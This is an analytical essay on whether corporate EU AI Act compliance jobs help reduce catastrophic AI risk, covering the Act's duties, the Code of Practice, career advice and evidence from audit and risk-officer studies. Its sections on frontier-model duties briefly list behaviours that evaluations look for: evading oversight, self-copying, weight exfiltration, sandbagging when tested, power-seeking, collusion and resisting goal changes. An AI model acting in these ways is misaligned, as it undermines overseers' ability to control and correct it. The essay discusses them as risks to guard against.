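# Whether corporate EU AI Act compliance jobs help reduce catastrophic AI risk

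## What the AI Act requires and who does the compliance work

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its requirements apply in stages. Companies that build or use AI in Europe now employ people, or pay consultants, to make sure the company complies and to show the authorities that it does. These jobs have titles like AI governance manager or AI officer. The Big Four accountancy and advisory firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) sell the same work as a service.

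A corporate AI Act compliance job could directly reduce catastrophic AI risk, the risk that advanced AI causes deaths or loss of human control on a very large scale. It could also build career capital, meaning the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that make someone more useful in a later job. Or it could take up several years of a person's career with paperwork that has nothing to do with catastrophe. Much depends on which part of the Act the job covers, because a bank that scores loan applicants must follow quite different rules from a frontier AI company, one that develops the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

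### Rules for high-risk systems

The Act uses "high-risk" as a legal label for AI systems in a list of sensitive fields (Annex III) and for AI systems that serve as safety parts of products under existing EU safety law, such as medical devices (Annex I). Passador (2025), in *The EU AI Act's Silent Impact on Corporate Roles*, shows that the label covers many ordinary business uses, including software that ranks job applicants, decides who gets a mortgage, prices life insurance, or grades exams, as well as control systems for power grids.

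Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market. CMS's *EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's guide for businesses, lists them. The provider must run a risk management process for as long as the system exists, covering known and foreseeable risks, including those from misuse. Its training and test data must be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible. It must write technical documentation, make sure the system logs its own operation, and design it so that a person can understand, override or stop it. Before launch, the system must undergo a conformity assessment, a check against all these requirements. Depending on the system, the provider does this check itself or hires a notified body, an outside organisation approved by public authorities. The provider then signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark, registers the system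 in an EU database, and monitors it in use.

The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has fewer duties, set out in Articles 26 and 27. It must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system's performance and keep its logs for at least six months. A bank that uses the system to score individual customers' creditworthiness must also assess the effect on their fundamental rights before first using it.

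### Rules for the most capable models

A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The Act classifies the strongest of these as general-purpose models with systemic risk. Systemic risk means a risk specific to the capabilities of such models, with effects on health, safety, security, rights or society that can spread at scale. The law presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps engineers count to measure computing work.

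Article 55 of the EU AI Act, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, gives these providers four duties. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders. The article is less than a page long, and most of the practical detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that providers can follow to show that they comply. A provider that doesn't follow the Code must demonstrate another adequate means of compliance.

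The Code's part on catastrophe is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Every signatory must examine four named risks, whatever else it finds:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning large and sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure;
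- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

This is close to a standard list of what people in AI safety worry about. The chapter names power-seeking, collusion between models and resistance to changes in a model's goals as things to look for.

Very few companies have to go through it. The independent experts who chaired the drafting assumed about 5 to 15 providers, but warned that the compute threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years unless the Commission updated it. There seems to be no official count of companies with high-risk systems. The Commission's impact assessment for the original 2021 proposal assumed that 5 to 15 percent of all AI applications would be high-risk. Since the rules can cover banks, insurers, schools and any employer that screens applicants with software, the number of organisations probably runs to many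 thousands. AI Act jobs in Europe therefore probably involve high-risk systems, or working out which systems count as high-risk, unless the employer is one of a handful of model developers.

### A credit score and a frontier model, step by step

Suppose one compliance officer works at a bank that has built its own credit-scoring system, which makes the bank both provider and deployer. Another works at a frontier AI company that has signed the Code and is developing a new model.

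Both first check whether the rules apply. The bank officer finds creditworthiness assessment on the Annex III list of high-risk uses. The counterpart compares the planned training run's compute with the 10^25 FLOP threshold and notifies the Commission if the run will meet it.

Next they have to say what could go wrong. The bank's risk file covers risks to the people the system scores: whether it turns down some groups more often than their records justify, whether the data are out of date, and whether a loan officer can see why a score came out low and overrule it. A recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, summarises the risks that the high-risk requirements address as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack, and lack of transparency. A wrongly refused mortgage can do a family serious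 harm, but the harm in this case is limited to individual applicants or, at worst, the bank's whole customer base.

Staff at the frontier company write scenarios for each of the four named risks and test the model against them. The European Commission text gives examples of methods, including red-teaming (organised attempts to make the model misbehave) and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model's help. The company must also run open-ended tests for behaviour nobody predicted, and consider whether the model can evade oversight, copy itself, automate AI research, or recognise that it is being tested and hold back. It then estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be.

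Before launching a credit-scoring system, the bank assesses the system's conformity itself; among Annex III systems, notified bodies currently have a role only for biometric ones. If the officer finds a shortfall, the bank must fix it before launch, or withdraw or recall the system if it is already in use. The frontier company must have defined capability tiers in advance, including at least one above the model's current level, and a safety margin to allow for errors in its own tests. It may continue development, release or use only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or hold back the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. This is the strongest provision in the chapter, but it has an obvious weakness because the company writes the acceptance criteria itself and only has to justify them.

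The paperwork differs in both its content and who reads it. The bank keeps its technical documentation for ten years and shows it to a national authority on request. The frontier company sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the day it releases the model. The company argues in the report that the risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would fail. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, any available reports by outside evaluators, and an outline of how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. It must normally send an update every six months for its most capable models.

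So no question in the bank's file concerns catastrophe, and most of the Model Report does.

### Where high-risk work comes closest

Compliance work on high-risk systems comes closest to addressing large-scale harm in critical infrastructure. An AI component that keeps a power grid or water supply within safe limits is a high-risk system, and its failure could hurt many people. The responsible compliance officer has to assess whether the component is robust and secure. The provider of a general-purpose model has to assess whether the model could help attackers bring down the same grid, as part of its work on cyber offence risks. The European Union also tightened the definition of a safety component this year. Software that only optimises performance or assists users does not fulfil a safety function, but a component still counts if its failure endangers people or property.

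Incident reporting is another area of overlap. Providers of high-risk systems must tell the authorities about deaths, serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. The Code has similar triggers, with deadlines of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The five-day category includes a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of secure storage, which has no equivalent at a bank. Incident reporting at an ordinary company could in principle give regulators early notice of a wider problem, but only after the harm has occurred.

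A company can also become the provider of a new model by heavily modifying somebody else's. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as exceptional. The guidelines of July 2025 set the cutoff at roughly a third of the computing used to train the original model, so modifying a model at the systemic-risk threshold would have to take more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP to qualify. A bank that fine-tunes a chatbot on its own documents uses far less.

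### What applies now

The two sets of duties now apply on different schedules. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Under the powers listed in the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the office can demand information and access to a model, require safeguards, fine a provider up to 3 percent of global annual turnover, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and may use these powers if the dialogues are not enough. Models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes.

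The high-risk duties, by contrast, have been delayed. They were due to start in August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so in July Parliament and Council adopted the amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Systems in the Annex III fields now have until December 2, 2027, and those in regulated products until August 2, 2028. The 2027 deadline covers credit assessment and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review.

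The high-risk duties also have a grace rule, which matters a good deal for anyone planning a career around them. If a private bank puts its scoring system into service before December 2027 and makes no significant change to the design afterwards, the duties do not apply to that system. It is hard to say how many banks can use this rule, since lenders do revise their models. Under the Omnibus, providers and deployers must still support their staff's AI literacy, but they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. For now, the bank officer is mostly preparing for rules that do not yet bind, while the counterpart at the frontier company works under a regulator whose powers are already in force.

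### The people who do it

Passador observes that the Act specifies what a company must do but not who inside the company must do it. The law treats the firm as one actor, although several departments share the work and may disagree about it. Companies divide the work in different ways. An in-house compliance officer sets up the risk process, carries out impact assessments and deals with regulators. In-house counsel work on who is liable when a system fails, what promises to get from suppliers, and what to do when EU rules conflict with those of another country. Some firms also appoint an AI officer to coordinate this work and supervise training. CMS recommends appointing one, but the Act does not require it.

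Frontier companies that sign the Code have less freedom here, because its chapter on responsibilities partly specifies who should do what. The chapter gives an example of an arrangement that counts as compliance. In it, a board committee oversees systemic risk, and the heads of research or product are responsible for the risks they create. A separate executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the process and may not also run research or product development. Internal audit provides assurance by checking the company's claims and reporting how far the board can rely on them. A compliance specialist could work under the risk executive or in internal audit, but the evaluations need people who can test models.

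EY's *Consulting* (2025) advertises a consulting job in Luxembourg for a manager of AI governance and implementation. The manager ensures that AI systems comply with the AI Act, writes governance frameworks, oversees data quality and privacy, and assesses risks so that models are "explainable, unbiased, and compliant with regulatory standards". The manager also looks for new business uses of AI, runs projects from conception to deployment, and sets up the engineering processes for releasing models. EY asks for a degree in computer science or a related field, experience in governance and risk management, and fluent English and French. The advertisement doesn't mention dangerous capabilities or loss of control. The job is at least as much about putting AI into use as about restraining it, though one vacancy is weak evidence about the whole profession.

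The best staffing figures come from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership and certification body. Its *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025) drew on a survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries. The privacy team had primary responsibility for AI governance in 22 percent of organisations, legal and compliance in another 22 percent, and IT in 17 percent. The IAPP also found that 23 percent of AI governance departments report to the general counsel, 17 percent to the chief executive and 14 percent to the chief information officer.

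In the survey, 98 percent of respondents expected to need more staff within a year, but only 8 percent of organisations were recruiting, probably because companies give the work to existing staff, often privacy lawyers. Most teams were small, and European organisations were less likely than North American ones to hire for AI governance, according to the full IAPP report. The survey dates from spring 2024, before the Act entered into force, so the market may have changed. Still, the results suggest that talk of a talent shortage doesn't guarantee that newcomers will find open jobs.

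Pay is good, especially in North America. The IAPP surveyed more than 1,600 people in March and April 2025 for its *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (Kanthasamy and Jones, 2025). The median salary was $151,800 for people who worked only on AI governance and $123,000 for those who worked only on privacy. Within the technology sector, the median was $221,000 for technical AI governance roles and $205,000 for legal and compliance roles. Across all the fields in the survey, the IAPP puts base salaries at $112,000 in Europe and $190,000 in North America. Respondents came from the IAPP's own community and at least 77 percent held one of its certificates, so the figures may be high for someone just starting out.

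No survey seems to have measured whether the postponement has cut hiring. The closest figure from 2026 is for privacy teams, which do much of the AI governance work. ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and governance, found that their median size had fallen from eight people to five in a year. But ISACA published that survey in January, half a year before the Omnibus became law, and did not ask about the AI Act's deadlines.

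## The cases for and against taking such a job

Much of the public argument about these jobs comes from the overlapping communities of AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited time and money. Some think ordinary compliance work trains people well and spreads concern about safety. Others think it is mostly irrelevant to catastrophic risk. The published career advice fits best with a third view, that the job's value depends on the employer and on what the person does next.

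### Compliance as a training ground

Some critics, including people inside effective altruism, think newcomers to AI governance learn more from a stable job at an ordinary institution than from following the common advice to found an organisation or join a small grant-funded one. They say that most people who have succeeded in AI governance spent at least a year outside effective altruist organisations, and that the most interesting remarks often come from people who know how mundane governance works. A compliance officer would presumably learn things that a research fellow may never see, such as how to get documentation from a busy engineering team or what happens when a legal requirement conflicts with a launch date.

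The same critics see such jobs as a hedge, because nobody knows when AI will become capable of causing a catastrophe or which policy will matter when it does. They think the movement has bet too heavily on grassroots campaigns for a global moratorium. If the danger is far off, people who spend the years before it working on everyday AI risks will gain experience and can make concern about catastrophe more respectable among their colleagues. If it is close, allies in peripheral sectors might still help in an unforeseen situation.

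The claim about successful careers is weaker than it sounds because it considers only people who made it into AI governance, leaving out everyone who took an ordinary job and never returned. The institutions the critics recommend by name, the OECD and the wider EU ecosystem, are also public. A year at the OECD brings regular contact with governments, but a year of classifying a bank's software may not. The claim is therefore a decent argument for working at ordinary employers in general, but a weaker one for corporate compliance.

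Katalina Hernandez makes a case specifically about compliance staff in *AI Safety Policy Needs to Train Legal Practitioners* (2026). Hernandez is head of legal at EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI systems for safety. The paper points out that somebody inside each company has to turn a law into procedures. In practice this falls to privacy officers, in-house lawyers and compliance teams, whom Hernandez calls the "people with the least exposure to AI Safety". Some of them approve mass deployments of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) as "low risk" without understanding the technical implications.

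Hernandez supports this with figures from the IAPP. More than half of the respondents designing an approach to AI governance were building it on top of a privacy programme, and more than 40 percent used existing privacy assessments to manage AI risk. Where the privacy team was in charge, 67 percent were confident about the AI Act, compared with 36 percent where IT was in charge. This is slightly worrying, since confidence about the Act is little evidence that anyone understands the model. Hernandez also describes a conference at which a safety researcher and an IAPP speaker both talk about "AI governance" but mean very different things by it.

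Hernandez expects companies to satisfy the letter of the rules until fines arrive, unless they have people who care about the rules' purpose. In the discussion under the post, Hernandez suggests that better-informed compliance staff at a company such as a bank could affect catastrophic risk by influencing which AI it buys. Lawyers who advise banks, telecoms companies and investment funds must look after the client's interests. If they come to believe that the safest AI is also the best choice for the client, money will move away from developers that neglect safety.

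This could work, but only if the lawyer knows which developer is safer in the relevant sense, the client listens, and enough clients switch for the developer to notice. One commenter thought the plan too unreliable if very powerful AI is only a few years away. Hernandez replied that the argument reflects a medium-term outlook. That seems fair, but it means the case is weaker the sooner one expects the danger.

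Hernandez also gives the best evidence against relying on such staff. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, requires many organisations to appoint an independent data protection officer who reports to the highest level of management. In 2023, 25 supervisory authorities analysed more than 17,000 responses about these officers and found problems including too few resources, too little expertise, conflicts of interest and no reporting line to top management. A practitioner who replied to the post said that the officer only advises, and that the team at Meta is smart and engaging but has no meaningful power. A compliance officer could therefore understand catastrophic risk well and still fail to change the company's decisions.

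Hernandez mainly calls for training people who already do compliance work, and helps run a seminar on frontier AI and law for them. Hernandez argues that sending committed graduates into companies would not be enough, because practice takes years to learn. However, Hernandez also observes that nearly all of the few lawyers who can follow a technical safety discussion end up in policy or standards, which is some reason for a few of them to take company jobs instead. Overall, the argument supports a privacy lawyer staying in a compliance job and learning about AI safety much more than it supports a graduate choosing a consultancy over a safety organisation.

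### Few duties about catastrophe, and better options

One argument against taking such a job is that few companies have any duties on catastrophic risk, so a compliance officer at most companies can do an excellent job without affecting that risk. Another is that the employer would have filled the post without them. The person's counterfactual impact is then only the difference between their work, for example on a credit-scoring file, and what another competent officer would have done.

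One senior professional, who is trying to move into AI safety alongside others with 20 to 30 years' experience, wrote that corporate AI governance would be a much easier switch and probably better paid, but seemed less impactful. This is one person's impression, given without detailed reasoning. The same person's sketch of what non-technical staff could do at a safety organisation is more useful. A policy lead would work out what a research result implies for regulation, a lawyer would draft text for a rule, and a communications lead would get it heard. If safety organisations hired that way, an experienced lawyer would have less reason to work in a compliance department first.

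The commenter who doubted Hernandez's purchasing route also argued that if powerful AI arrives soon, governance is likely to matter at only a few companies. But the commenter added that there may be more such companies than people think, because dangerous biological capabilities might be available outside the leading developers. The commenter also noted that practitioners could still help to write laws, join the companies that matter, or widen the range of voices in favour of regulation. Only the last of these is possible without leaving an ordinary compliance job.

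Some people go further and think compliance can hinder safety. In the same discussion, the commenter argued that lawsuits push AI companies to focus on defensive compliance rather than on whether a system will remain safe as it becomes more capable. Another participant objected that this would be a reason never to sue any company. The commenter replied that safe development of advanced AI is unusually hard to standardise and that courts have little experience of it, but neither convinced the other. The worry seems better founded where a rule requires a completed form than where it requires open-ended testing, as the Code of Practice does, so it counts more against the job at the bank than the one at a frontier company.

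Compliance work could also give false reassurance. *AI policy in the US government*, a career review by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, warns officials against giving the impression that AI risks are being managed when they aren't. The same warning applies to companies. If a company meets every requirement for a high-risk system, its board or the public may assume that the dangers of AI in general have been dealt with.

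As for the better options, the fullest list for Europe is an anonymous guide, *Current paths to impact in EU AI Policy (Feb ’24)* (2024), by someone who describes considerable time in the field. It calls the AI Office the largest opportunity overall. It then suggests:

- national authorities that will enforce the Act, and the think tanks that advise on enforcement;
- the private offices of European commissioners, the Commission's AI policy unit, national administrations, and members of the European Parliament;
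- standards work at CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies;
- the policy team at ASML, the Dutch company whose machines are essential for making advanced chips, or the Dutch government's work on restricting their export.

The author recommends a corporate job but doesn't discuss ordinary compliance work, even to reject it. The guide is about how to shape policy, and it was written before the Act entered into force, when there was hardly any compliance work to recommend. Some of its advice is also out of date, since it described standards work as an option for the following year or so. The omission is only mild evidence that someone who knew Brussels well saw more direct routes.

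Lawyers have other options too. *What lawyers can do for AI safety*, by a barrister with more than a decade in litigation and human rights, urges them to help build a movement and political will.

This side of the argument is most convincing on direct impact. It is less convincing when it compares the compliance job with one at the AI Office, because many applicants won't have an offer there. The guide says that many of the positions it lists require some career capital. The fair comparison is with whatever else a person could get this year, which for a mid-level privacy lawyer in Milan might be another privacy job.

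### The employer and the next step

80,000 Hours has published more advice on AI governance careers than anyone else in this debate, but it has given no verdict on AI Act compliance at ordinary companies, and both sides could easily read too much into that. Its main AI governance review dates from 2023 and was last updated in August 2024, according to its *Topic archive*. The review discusses compliance only as work inside companies that develop advanced AI. In the 2023 version, 80,000 Hours told readers not to take an option's absence from its list of places to work as a recommendation against it.

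*Technical governance*, one of 80,000 Hours' current reviews, does recommend related work in third-party auditing, which checks whether companies are following the rules. Governments often rely on private auditors because they have the expertise. 80,000 Hours expects the field to grow as more AI regulation takes effect, though in 2023 it knew of few openings. Its main example is METR, a nonprofit that tests whether models have dangerous capabilities. Other auditors might check how much computing power a developer uses or how well it protects its models from theft.

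The example is a specialist evaluator, so this should not be read as an endorsement of AI assurance at the Big Four. The main prerequisite for the path is a quantitative background, especially in computer science or machine learning, which a lawyer with three years of AI Act work would usually lack. But 80,000 Hours says the technical requirements are lower than people often assume, and several experts it spoke to valued people who can connect technical and policy discussions. Someone from compliance who learned to read an evaluation report might fit that description.

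The same review calls governance work inside frontier companies "critically important" because internal decisions affect what gets deployed and what regulators find out. This work can be close to compliance. Google DeepMind, for example, is hiring a governance manager to turn external standards and oversight requirements into internal safety, security and compliance practices, at a salary of $188,000 to $205,000. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board lists the job under "direct high impact". As advertised, both this job and EY's in Luxembourg involve reading the rules, writing procedures and getting people to follow them, but DeepMind's procedures apply to some of the most capable models in the world.

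In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024), 80,000 Hours gives its recommendation as "it's complicated". Most jobs at these companies, including those in sales, operations and human resources, speed up the development of systems that could cause a catastrophe, and 80,000 Hours suggests avoiding them unless the applicant has great trust in the company's leadership. It is more favourable to safety research, information security, some governance research, and work on the policies and processes for releasing systems safely.

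Neither list names AI Act compliance. Preparing the Code's Model Report looks like the last of the favoured roles, while handling copyright or customer privacy at the same company looks more like general business support. So even "work at a frontier company" is too coarse a rule, and an applicant would need to ask which part of the Act the job covers. They would also need to keep asking after the first interview, since 80,000 Hours has heard of companies steering applicants for risk-reduction roles towards other positions.

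Its other warnings are about how the job affects the person doing it. Colleagues may gradually persuade a new employee to take the risks less seriously, more for social reasons than good ones. High pay makes it hard to leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Governments and independent evaluators may also hesitate to hire someone from a frontier company, especially someone who still owns shares in it. The 2024 guide, however, described experience at a general-purpose AI company as useful for joining the AI Office. Both could be right if the experience gets a candidate noticed but the shares then make employers hesitate. 80,000 Hours advises keeping friends and savings outside the company and being ready to quit.

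It also rejects the excuse that someone else would do the job anyway. An offer is some evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the next candidate, which makes taking the job worse if the work is harmful. The same reasoning slightly weakens the replaceability argument against ordinary compliance jobs, since a good officer at a bank presumably does make a difference, though to the bank's credit scoring rather than to catastrophic risk.

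The advice on career capital is more favorable to indirect routes. The technical governance review suggests trying a job in industry as one way to test fit. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* includes "regulatory work" among the related fields that can build a foundation for later research. That could mean working for a regulator, dealing with one on a company's behalf, or both, so it only weakly supports recommending a consultancy. The US government review counts jobs at AI companies as credentials and argues that implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than ideas. A compliance officer knows about implementation, but from the regulated company's side.

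People who want to move into policy work can apply to programmes such as Talos Network's AI Policy Leaders Programme in Brussels, which offers mid-career professionals €5,000 a month, mentorship, placements and contacts in European AI policy. Taking a compliance job with a plan to apply to such a programme after two years is a different choice from taking the same job with no plan.

This position can excuse almost any job, because nearly everyone can name a next step and a plan to leave in two years is easy to make. What 80,000 Hours says about high pay at frontier companies probably also applies, though less strongly, to a well-paid consultancy job where the next promotion is always a year away. The plan is more credible if it includes a specific destination, some study of AI safety on the side, and a date to start applying.

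### Where the positions part

Some of the disagreement depends on how soon people expect dangerous AI, which employment data can't settle. But two of the disputed points are matters of fact. The first is whether compliance work changes what companies do. If it does, Hernandez's privacy officers are worth training and the risk executive at a frontier company has real influence. If companies mostly produce documents, even the most relevant compliance job may achieve little. The second is whether people and skills move from ordinary compliance into work on frontier AI. If they often do, a few years at a bank or a Big Four firm could be a sensible start, even though the work itself doesn't affect catastrophic risk. If they rarely do, applying directly to the AI Office or an evaluator looks better, even if it means several rejections.

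## Whether compliance work changes what companies do

Nobody can yet measure what AI Act compliance has changed, because the high-risk duties do not apply yet and the AI Office has had its powers for only four months. The best evidence comes from studies of privacy law, bank risk management, pollution control in India, and a New York City law on hiring software. None of these closely matches the AI Act, and the studies differ a lot in quality. The Indian study was a randomised experiment, while the privacy research relies mostly on interviews.

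### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that screens people for jobs or promotions, a use of AI that the AI Act treats as high-risk. Since July 2023, employers that use such software in the city have had to hire an independent auditor every year to test it for race and sex bias. They must post a summary of the results on their website and tell applicants about the software. The auditor's main figure is the impact ratio. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but the city law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a much lower ratio and still comply.

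Few employers published an audit report or a notice to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for these documents as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found audit reports from 18 of the 391 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit report.

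The study can't show that this was mass evasion, although it looks like it. The law applies only if the software replaces human judgement or outweighs the other factors in a decision, and employers decide for themselves whether it does. Two companies could use the same product and have different legal duties because they give its scores different weight. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when an outsider can't tell whether a company is ignoring the law or has nothing to report. The sample also leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices that arrive only after someone applies.

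The contents of the published audits are more suspicious. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet in interviews for a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many hiring tools, if not most, fall below that line. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A lawyer might well advise this, because the city's fines come to at most $547,500 a year and a bad ratio could help someone bring a much larger discrimination case. A compliance officer who relayed that advice would serve the employer competently but defeat the purpose of the law. One company did say it avoids such tools for New York jobs in order to comply, which is a real change in conduct but may not have made hiring any fairer.

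Little had improved a year later. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, covering about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. Many audits lacked demographic data on some applicants, and the gaps were often large enough to hide a ratio below 0.8.

New York City did little to enforce its AI hiring law. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. The responsible city department had checked the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. 75 percent of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.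 The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may become stricter.

New York mostly shows what happens when companies decide whether a rule applies to them and hardly anyone checks. Under the AI Act, too, a company first decides whether its own system is high-risk. But the Act sets requirements for the system itself as well as for disclosure, and authorities can demand the technical file without waiting for a complaint. It is unclear whether they will have enough staff to read many files.

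### Privacy officers with and without influence

Privacy law has a longer record, and many privacy professionals now work on AI governance. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers had identified as industry leaders. They largely agreed with critics at the time that American privacy law, as written, was weak and incomplete. But they found that leading companies were putting more emphasis on preventing uses of data that would violate customers' expectations, beyond the usual notices and consent forms. They credited the Federal Trade Commission, which had taken on the role of privacy regulator, along with privacy advocates, market and media pressure, and the growth of the privacy profession.

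*Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) found that privacy compliance was much closer to box-ticking. Waldman spent twenty months interviewing privacy professionals, lawyers and engineers, went to industry conferences, and studied the compliance products that vendors sell to companies. The paper's explanation draws on legal scholar Lauren Edelman's work on American laws against workplace discrimination. When a law is vague, a company's compliance staff decide what it means in practice, and they often focus on avoiding lawsuits and investigations. They write policies, run training courses and keep audit trails. Once most companies have these, judges and regulators start to accept them as proof of compliance, whether or not they protect anyone.

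Both accounts could be true, partly because they describe different people. Bamberger and Mulligan mainly interviewed the most respected privacy officers in the field, who had some reason to describe their own work favourably. Waldman also talked to the engineers who build the products. Privacy officers might think about customers' trust, but many engineers thought about which choices to offer users, made privacy decisions case by case, and put speed and efficiency first. Even a privacy officer with the chief executive's support may not affect a product if nobody consults the privacy team during its design. Neither study measured whether companies misused less data, so both are better evidence of how the work is organised than of its results.

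Outside pressure probably explains more of the difference. An officer who can credibly warn of an FTC investigation or a newspaper story has an argument that executives will listen to. The officer loses that argument if the regulator accepts a training record as proof of compliance. The privacy team at Meta that a practitioner described to Hernandez as smart but powerless may have had no such threat to point to, although one remark is too little evidence to be sure.

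Waldman disagrees more directly with Bamberger and Mulligan about vague rules. He thinks vagueness lets companies water the law down. Bamberger and Mulligan told the privacy scholar Daniel Solove that they extended their interviews to Germany, France, Spain and the UK for the book *Privacy on the Ground*. According to the publisher's summary, companies in the more rule-bound countries, like France and Spain, tended towards compliance processes and did not embed privacy in the business. Vague rules may help a capable officer ask for more than the minimum when the company fears the regulator, and help the company do less when it doesn't. Waldman agrees that clear rules can also fail if they only prescribe procedures, because companies can then use software to generate the paper trail.

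The high-risk part of the AI Act requires a lot of documents, so the result at many companies seems likely to resemble what happened in France and Spain. The Code of Practice leaves more to judgement, so its effect will depend heavily on how demanding the AI Office is.

### Risk officers at banks

Research on banks can at least compare the strength of internal controls with later outcomes. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) covers 72 listed American bank groups that held 78 percent of the banking system's assets in 2007. The researchers tested whether strong, independent risk managers restrain excessive risk-taking, or whether banks appoint powerless ones merely to satisfy supervisors.

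The study's index combined six facts about each bank. Four were about the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were about the board's risk committee: whether any independent member had financial experience, and whether it met more often than average. The outcome was tail risk, the average loss on the bank's shares over their worst 5 percent of trading days in a year.

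Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher returns during the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, a higher index in one year was also associated with lower tail risk in the next, after controlling for size and other characteristics.

Every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer by 2008, up from 40 percent in 1994, so having one cannot explain why some banks did better that year. The officer's standing varied much more. Across all banks and years, the risk officer was an executive in about 40 percent of cases and among the five best paid in about 20 percent. The index doesn't show which of its parts mattered most, but it gives some reason to care less about whether a company has a risk officer than about how senior that officer is.

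It is less clear whether the officers caused the lower losses. A cautious bank might both avoid risky loans and promote its risk officer, in which case the promotion is only a sign of caution. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this, since banks that had high tail risk during the 1998 Russian crisis had weaker controls than others over the following decade. Comparing each bank with itself over time accounts for lasting differences in culture, but not for changes in how cautious a bank is. After a recent scare, for example, a bank may cut its risks and strengthen its controls together. Further statistical tests suggested that such changes could not explain the whole relationship, but Ellul and Yerramilli concede that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

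The result is also harder to apply to AI. A bank's risk officer protects the bank from its own losses, which shareholders want to avoid, but most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the company. A risk officer at a frontier AI company may therefore be less able to appeal to the company's self-interest when arguing against a profitable release.

### When the polluter pays the auditor

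Consultants have a different problem, because the company they assess also pays them. The best test comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants must submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. On paper, the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

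Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. Half kept the existing system. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

- they assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements;
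- an independent agency repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning;
- in the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate their readings were.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when 59 percent actually did, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. Auditors often reported readings just below the limit. Some plants paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors probably skipped some of them.

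Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked for plants in both groups during the same period reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't choosing and paying them. Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punishes most severely.

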